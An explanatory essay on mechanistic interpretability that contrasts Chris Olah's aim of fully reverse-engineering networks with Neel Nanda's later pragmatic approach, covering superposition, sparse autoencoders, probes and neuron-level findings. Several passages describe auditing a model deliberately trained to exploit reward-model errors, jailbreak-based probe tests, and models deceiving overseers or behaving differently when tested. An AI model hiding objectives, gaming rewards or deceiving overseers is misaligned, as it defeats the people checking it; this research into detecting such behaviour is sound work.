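# Interpretability as empirical science: the views of Chris Olah and Neel Nanda

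## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and researchers disagree about where to start. Those who work on agent foundations want a mathematical theory of agents and goals before anyone trusts a powerful system. Empiricists such as Chris Olah and Neel Nanda expect to learn more by studying the neural networks that already exist.

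Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic. *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* (Jay, 2026) traces his career back to a blog of illustrated machine-learning tutorials. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and says he previously worked under Olah at Anthropic.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program whose source code never existed. Programmers normally write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary file that hardly anyone can read. With a neural network, engineers choose an objective, and training turns it directly into a huge collection of numbers, which is why the network needs to be reverse-engineered. This means working back from the numbers to something like source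 code. Olah expects this to be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it, though that would not make it impossible.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse-engineering into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. The strongest form, ambitious reverse-engineering, aims for a near-complete and faithful account of how the network computes. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope as reading a network the way we read a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Much of the difficulty arises at the first step, because it is far from obvious what the parts are.

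### Neurons, features and circuits

The obvious candidate is the neuron. A network that recognises images passes pixel values through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every image, but the weights stay fixed after training.

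In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) worked out how a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responds to cars. Neurons in earlier layers respond to windows and to wheels. The car neuron has positive weights on windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and on wheels in the lower part. Suppose, for illustration, that both weights are 1 and the constant is −1.5. A window above a wheel gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron is active. A window alone gives −0.5, which becomes zero. Anyone who knows what the inputs stand for can read the weights as a rule that windows above wheels indicate a car.

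The example illustrates the field's two basic terms, feature and circuit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, here "window", "wheel" or "car". A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation, here detecting a car. Olah and colleagues stress that claims about circuits can be proven wrong, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

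A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a combination of many. If a layer has two neurons, their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. If it has 500, their activations are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in this space, which may lie along one axis or combine many.

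This is more a working picture than a definition. Olah says he has no compelling definition of a feature. He leans towards "a fundamental unit of the neural network's computation" but doesn't know how to make that precise. Theory-minded readers find this unsatisfactory. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers need a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of before they can say where one circuit ends and another begins.

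### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are harder to interpret than the car neuron. InceptionV1 also has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share a subtle visual property, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

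This is a serious obstacle to reading a network neuron by neuron. The reader can no longer tell from a high activation whether the image contains a cat or a car. The weights are ambiguous too, because a strong connection to the next layer might matter for cats, for cars or for both. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine separately.

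The best-known explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes polysemanticity, which is the observation, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the idea in networks small enough to analyse completely, and the smallest interesting case can be worked out on paper.

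A layer of two neurons might have to represent three features: car, cat and boat. Each feature is an arrow in the plane formed by the two neurons' activations. Arrows at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a plane has room for only two such arrows. Spacing three arrows 120 degrees apart makes each pair interfere equally, with car at (1, 0), cat at (−0.5, 0.87) and boat at (−0.5, −0.87). To store an image, the network adds the arrows of the features present. To read out a feature, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the results.

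| Features present, at strength 1 | Stored point | Read-out for car, cat, boat | After cutting off negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and cat | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Car, cat and boat | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a car alone, the false signals for cat and boat are both negative, so setting negative values to zero gives exactly the right output. With a car and a cat together, the outputs for both are half what they should be. With all three, the signals cancel out and every output is zero. The neurons in this layer are also hard to interpret individually, because the horizontal one has the same activation, −0.5, for a cat and a boat.

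The scheme therefore works only when features are rarely active together. If each feature appears in one image out of a hundred, independently of the others, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.00015 per image. Giving car and cat a neuron each and ignoring boats produces an error of 0.01, more than sixty times as large. But if each feature appears in half of the images, the triangle's error rises to about 0.56, and ignoring boats is slightly better at 0.5.

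Elhage and colleagues found that such arrangements can emerge from training. They trained networks of the form x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features, W compresses them into fewer neurons, Wᵀ reads them back out, b is an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two neurons, training kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. When the features were rarely active, the network stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon if they were equally important. Without the ReLU, the features never overlapped. Larger layers have far more room for overlapping features than a two-neuron layer, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

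These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. This is still disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, despite having co-written *Zoom In*.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the network predicts that kind's word with certainty and otherwise gives the other three words equal probability, for an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the network always gives two words equal probability, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron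 acquires two meanings although no features overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, they are still present as directions, and the problem is to find those directions from the activations alone. Researchers train a second network for this purpose, a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations x of a layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

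Each d is a feature's direction in the dictionary, each f is that feature's strength on the current input (zero or positive), and b is a constant offset. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of activations from a 512-neuron layer in a small language model.

Training minimises two quantities at once:

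(squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The distance is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty on the size of the active features, weighted by λ. Some designs limit the number of active features directly. The triangle shows why one of these constraints is needed. The arrows for car, cat and boat add up to zero, so the stored point for a lone car equals one car arrow, but also two car arrows plus a cat arrow and a boat arrow. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly. The penalty selects the correct description, the lone car, because its strengths add up to 1, while the other's add up to 4.

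The resulting features can be much more specific than neurons. One feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes) but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Even the neuron in the layer with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

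The reconstruction is imperfect, so the dictionary leaves part of the network undescribed. Researchers gauge the loss by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, in which GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

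Even a dictionary with better figures than this may omit much of the model. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even nine in ten, and still raise the usual measure of prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit. The remainder isn't just noise. According to Sharkey and colleagues, much of it can be predicted from the original activations, so autoencoders may be missing something structured. This matters to anyone searching for a rare and dangerous mechanism, because the dictionary could omit it.

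### Probes, steering vectors and causal evidence

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The researcher chooses the property before training, whereas with an autoencoder someone has to work out afterwards what thousands of directions mean. To build a probe for cars, a researcher collects images labelled "car" or "no car", records a layer's activations on each, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new images, the layer contains information about whether a car is present.

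Even if a probe can detect cars from a layer's activations, the network may not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues say that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Cars mostly appear on roads, so the probe may really be detecting roads. Or the layer may contain information about cars that no later layer uses.

A steering vector allows a more direct test. It is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations to change the network's behaviour. Researchers often compute one by averaging the activations over examples that have some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. Neurons in language models already work in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as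 input.

Changing an activation gives stronger evidence than observing a correlation because the input and weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from the change. Bricken and colleagues needed this kind of evidence for their Arabic feature. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, so the feature might have reflected a pattern in the text that played no part in the model's predictions. When they set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the effect on the output again fitted their interpretation.

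Interventions can mislead too. Setting a feature to zero tests whether the network depends on it for a given input, but adding a large steering vector may push the activations into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The experiment then shows that the direction can drive the behaviour, but not whether it normally does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out a more basic problem, which is that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternative hypotheses, and an untrained copy of the same network is an obvious place to start.

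## Chris Olah's case for studying networks as a natural science

The fullest early account of why Olah expects this work to help with safety is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, who at the time led an interpretability team called Clarity at OpenAI. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation and might not be what Olah believed. Olah commented that it was "pretty accurate", but credited much of the thinking to his colleagues and to a wider circle around the online journal Distill.

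According to Hubinger, one of Olah's biggest differences with others in AI safety was that he thought very strong interpretability was possible. Olah thought the program recovered from a network might be enormous, but that people could read it and it would be faithful to the network. He thought so because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to put in the effort could inspect every neuron.

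One commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether "faithful" meant reproducing every output exactly. Gabriel Goh, a member of Clarity, discussed the question with Olah and proposed a working definition in which the readable version should be able to replace the network without affecting its final accuracy. Goh allowed rounding the weights and deleting weights that made no difference, but not readable approximations. The GPT-4 dictionary described earlier falls far short of this standard.

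### The predicted legibility curve

Olah's hopes depend on whether networks become harder to interpret as they become more capable. He predicted that interpretability would fall, rise and then fall again. Very simple models are easy to interpret because, as in a linear regression, each coefficient gives the effect of one input. Somewhat larger models are confusing, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. More capable models can express the proper concepts, which makes them clearer. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. He expected the improvement to continue up to about human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that are still crisp but alien to us.

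A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, belonged on this curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but assumed it had abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could learn them with effort, and he pictured the final decline as networks becoming gradually harder to understand, not suddenly impossible to understand. Hubinger thought the decline might not happen if AI helped people interpret the network.

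Two image classifiers are weak evidence for a curve that extends to human level and beyond. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, also doubted that clear concepts make a network readable. People have human concepts, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

### What interpretability would be for

Hubinger lists four uses for interpretability in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Before releasing a system, developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they could discard the system and train another. Hubinger adds the condition that the system isn't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools. To measure progress, the Clarity team used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles.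 Another has to use only interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues played a version of this game with a language model, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out what it was doing. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors access to a model's weights and training data, but interpretability was only part of the reason the teams succeeded. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and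 wrote prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The data contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited, whereas an objective that arose by accident would probably leave less obvious traces.

Olah also hoped that understanding networks would change how people build them. Machine-learning researchers mostly try many variations and keep whatever scores best. If they understood why a model worked, they could design it deliberately and foresee how it might fail. In the comments he argued that an ordinary experiment gives only one or two bits of information, because the error goes either up or down, and that looking inside the model could give far more. He acknowledged that deliberate design was still far off. His team had noticed that InceptionV1's neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggested adding neurons there, but someone else had inserted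 extra layers more or less at random, along with a dozen other changes, and ended up with a far better model.

Success at deliberate design would also speed up AI development, which worries many people in AI safety. Hubinger replies that interpretability speeds up development only if deliberate design beats trial and error, in which case the field has also moved to a safer way of building. Olah bet that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm of faster development. He could be wrong if partial understanding is enough to make systems more powerful but not to make them safe, a possibility another commenter raised.

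Another use is feedback on how a model reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. During training, developers could penalise a model for reaching a correct answer in a way they dislike. In an earlier article, Olah and his co-authors warned that such training may produce a model that only looks good when examined with the tool.

The most unusual proposal is "microscope AI", a term that Olah credits to Cammarata. Developers would train a model to predict data, look inside to see what it had learned, and leave people to act on that knowledge, instead of building agents that act in the world. Hubinger contrasts using Google Translate with accessing everything the program has implicitly learned about language. Olah conceded that agents would probably be more competitive and placed most of his hopes elsewhere. Filan suggested Go as a test. Players had learned a lot from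 the moves of strong Go programs, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one.

Olah wanted the field to recognize researchers for explaining models and cataloguing their circuits, instead of mainly for raising benchmark scores. He founded Distill to publish such work in a form that universities would take seriously. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who have experience studying circuits that nobody designed.

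### *Zoom In* and the standards of a young science

*Zoom In* (2020) turned this wish into a research programme. Olah and colleagues took early cell biology as their model. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, of which two survive in modern biology. The third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating strong claims even at that risk, and offered three of their own:

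- **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- **Circuits** are just as open to rigorous study and understanding.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

Universality largely determines how much work the programme involves. If it holds, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and reuse it on each new model. If it fails, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope these don't change every year. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different image classifiers, but they called their evidence for universality anecdotal.

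They wrote much more about the curve detectors, a family of InceptionV1 neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. They gave four kinds of evidence about what activates these neurons. Images optimised to activate them show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves also activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron became inactive and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

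The other three kinds of evidence concern the circuit. The incoming weights can be read as a procedure for detecting curves. Neurons in later layers use the output as expected, for instance to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. Olah and colleagues admit that none of this evidence fully rules out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus, but they think it meets the standards of neuroscience.

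The methodological argument starts from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described fields that don't yet agree on what to study or how to judge results. Olah and colleagues saw interpretability as one of these fields. Some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods and others wanted user studies, but both mainly measure whether a method is useful. *Zoom In* proposes asking whether the resulting statements about a network are true, as biologists do with statements about an organism. Because it is hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about a whole network, the paper suggests starting with circuits small enough that researchers can catch a wrong claim.

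Some people in the field worried that such work was too qualitative to count as science. Olah and colleagues answered that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. His result was qualitative, and it changed biology. Many other qualitative programmes have led nowhere, so the comparison removes the objection but gives little reason to expect success.

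### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now says that some of the paper's best-known findings were wrong. He argues that he and Olah misread their evidence for superposition. In 2019 they found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that nothing retrieves it, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

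Cammarata has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Zoom In* denied that the two had anything in common. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. *Zoom In* deserves credit for making claims specific enough to be overturned. But the original reading relied on images optimised to activate the neuron, and such images are also one of the seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors.

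Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Because one could invent a plausible story afterward for any odd combination of things a neuron detects, the most convincing cases are those in which he watched the neuron develop.

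His experiments also bear on Olah's curve. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable, though the small ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If these results hold up, Olah was right that better models can be clearer but wrong about why weaker ones are confusing.

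The essay's most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata counts each side as a separate "pole". He and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

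The 90% is a rough figure. According to Cammarata's footnotes, it depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what the auditor regards as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also wrongly attributed unrelated functions to this neuron because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata says he included the number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership.

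The same summary paraphrases two less enthusiastic reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Both reacted in October, before Goodfire published its technical evidence.

That evidence came in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that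 activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because even a vague description excludes most random text.

Two harder tests gave more impressive results. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions, and in passages where the neuron was strongly active, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. So the October criticism that this was only a hunch no longer holds, although some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, according to the paper.

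Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the study's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

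In the second part, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is close to what Olah wanted from the auditing game.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This weakens the case for training a sparse autoencoder first and accepting its reconstruction errors.

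### From labelled neurons to understood computations

A label for a neuron describes what activates it or what it contributes. Someone could correctly label the window, wheel and car neurons in InceptionV1 without knowing that the windows have to be above the wheels, because that rule is in the weights. *Zoom In* went further with the curve detectors, and the researchers understood the rule well enough to rebuild it by hand. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons influence one another, but a good description of each neuron still doesn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

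The number of neurons involved is large, and it grows. In inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous authors measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about twenty times higher. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts:

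| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

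The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the model in every family, which is mildly encouraging. Still, a person who spent one minute on each of the 286,000 neurons would need almost 600 eight-hour days to study a single token. Olah's suggestion of inspecting every neuron is now realistic only if AI agents do most of the work, and then people have to trust the agents' descriptions.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse once the count includes a group of neurons that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Under Goodfire's rule, the share of active neurons kept rises from about 8% to about 18%. And a 2.9% rise in loss, small as it is, would fail Goh's definition of faithfulness, which allowed no loss of accuracy.

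A language model also has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and a list of neuron labels doesn't explain what these layers do. Cammarata himself says that his findings are not a full solution and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from full understanding towards nearer-term safety work.

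For safety, the hardest cases are those missing from ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to explain harmful behaviour and, if possible, to anticipate it before anyone had seen it. A description can predict a neuron's activity well on billions of ordinary tokens and still miss what the neuron does in a situation that almost never occurs. Olah and colleagues could not rule out that even a curve detector also responds to some rare second stimulus, and a mechanism for deceiving overseers might be active only in a similarly rare situation.

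## Neel Nanda's move from full understanding to practical tasks

Nanda started from the same premise as Olah, that researchers can work out what a trained network does by forming hypotheses about it and trying to disprove them. His best-known early result goes further than the neuron descriptions of 2026 because it explains a whole computation from input to output. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113, and then worked out how it did so.

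### A network that adds by rotating

Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. At first it memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Machine-learning researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

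The network had found a general rule, and the rule was trigonometry. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles for a and b with two standard identities:

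cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives the position reached by rotating through a and then through b. Wrapping around at 113 needs no extra step, because 113 steps lead back to the starting point. The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency isn't enough to identify that answer, because some wrong answers score almost as high. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. The wrong answer 45 is 8 too high, and at frequency 14 eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998. It scores lower at the other four frequencies. If all five count equally, 45 gets a total of 1.4 and 37 gets 5.

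The first hint was a regular wave pattern in the weights. Since that could have been a coincidence, the researchers also tested predictions of the hypothesis that could have failed. If it was right, the output weights should be made up of cosine and sine waves at the five frequencies, and ten such waves reproduced them with an error below 0.55%. The scoring formula should also match the network's outputs, and it explained 95% of their variance. The loss on unseen pairs fell when the researchers substituted the formula for the real outputs. Removing the five key frequencies from the network left it no better than chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance.

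Knowing the mechanism also let them explain the late jump. They tracked how well the network performed with only the key frequencies and how badly it performed without them, and both measures showed steady progress before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network was already building the rotation circuit while memorised answers still dominated its output. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, which pushes weights towards small values during training, removed the memorised answers.

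The work on modular addition shows about as clearly as one could ask that reverse-engineering is possible. But people already understood the mathematical structure of modular addition, so the researchers could recognise the algorithm when they saw it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, notes that the wave decomposition is specific to modular addition.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks with different architectures and training settings learned different circuits even for this one task, though the paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that the circuits share. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a large language model uses to write an essay, or whether it has one compact enough to recognise.

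### A year of sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would give an interpretable description of any activation in a large model. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. The figures improved, but Nanda says in the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would let researchers do.

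So the team began testing what the dictionaries were useful for. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues reported a test on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test prompts used jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals, that were not in the training data. The team expected a probe built from a few interpretable autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But the linear probe performed almost perfectly and the autoencoder probes did worse, so the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

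*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoders in settings where concepts are hard to detect. Autoencoders outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers had hoped the autoencoders would do better. In their informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly getting promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

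Neuroscience has had a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions, because the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. A plausible explanation of a neural network can be just as meaningless, which is a good reason to ask whether it helps with anything.

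By the end of 2025 Nanda's team had concluded that reconstruction error was a poor guide and that relying on it had been a significant tactical mistake. The team still valued autoencoders for discovery. In one project it supervised, researchers studying made-up answers happened to find features that seemed to be active when a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know.

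The negative results are therefore mainly evidence against using autoencoders to detect concepts that someone can already label. They are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is closer to what Olah wanted from an audit.

### The "Pragmatic Vision"

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as their goal. Dictionaries kept leaving a substantial error, and larger ones found new concepts that smaller ones had missed. Networks also partly compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. And modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining a single step of computation covers less of what they do.

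The team thinks networks have some legible structure behind their main behaviours, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible part but made little progress on the rest, which the team is willing to leave unexplained.

Its alternative starts with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Since those models don't exist yet, researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. Better reconstruction is not a good proxy task, because nobody knows what goal it would be progress towards.

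Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally in a setting that resembles future systems. They then have to find an objective way to check their findings. The team aims for two weeks of exploration and recommends at most one extension. It doesn't consider toy models a promising place to start, because their quirks may not carry over to large models. Nanda's own modular addition study would need special justification under this rule.

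The other main rule is to try the simplest methods first. Researchers should spend a few days on prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before building anything elaborate. The team no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

Nanda and his co-authors start from the premises that the main priority is making AGI go well and that research should pay off within about ten years. They give particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Even if it were 20 years away, they would want quick feedback, because they think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. They also expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. Someone who rejects that would have less reason to value proxy tasks on today's models, although they point out that the same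 objection applies to almost all empirical safety work.

A proxy task can also mislead researchers who optimise too hard for it, because they end up solving the test instead of the problem. Nanda and his co-authors give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, and to change the task when they find one.

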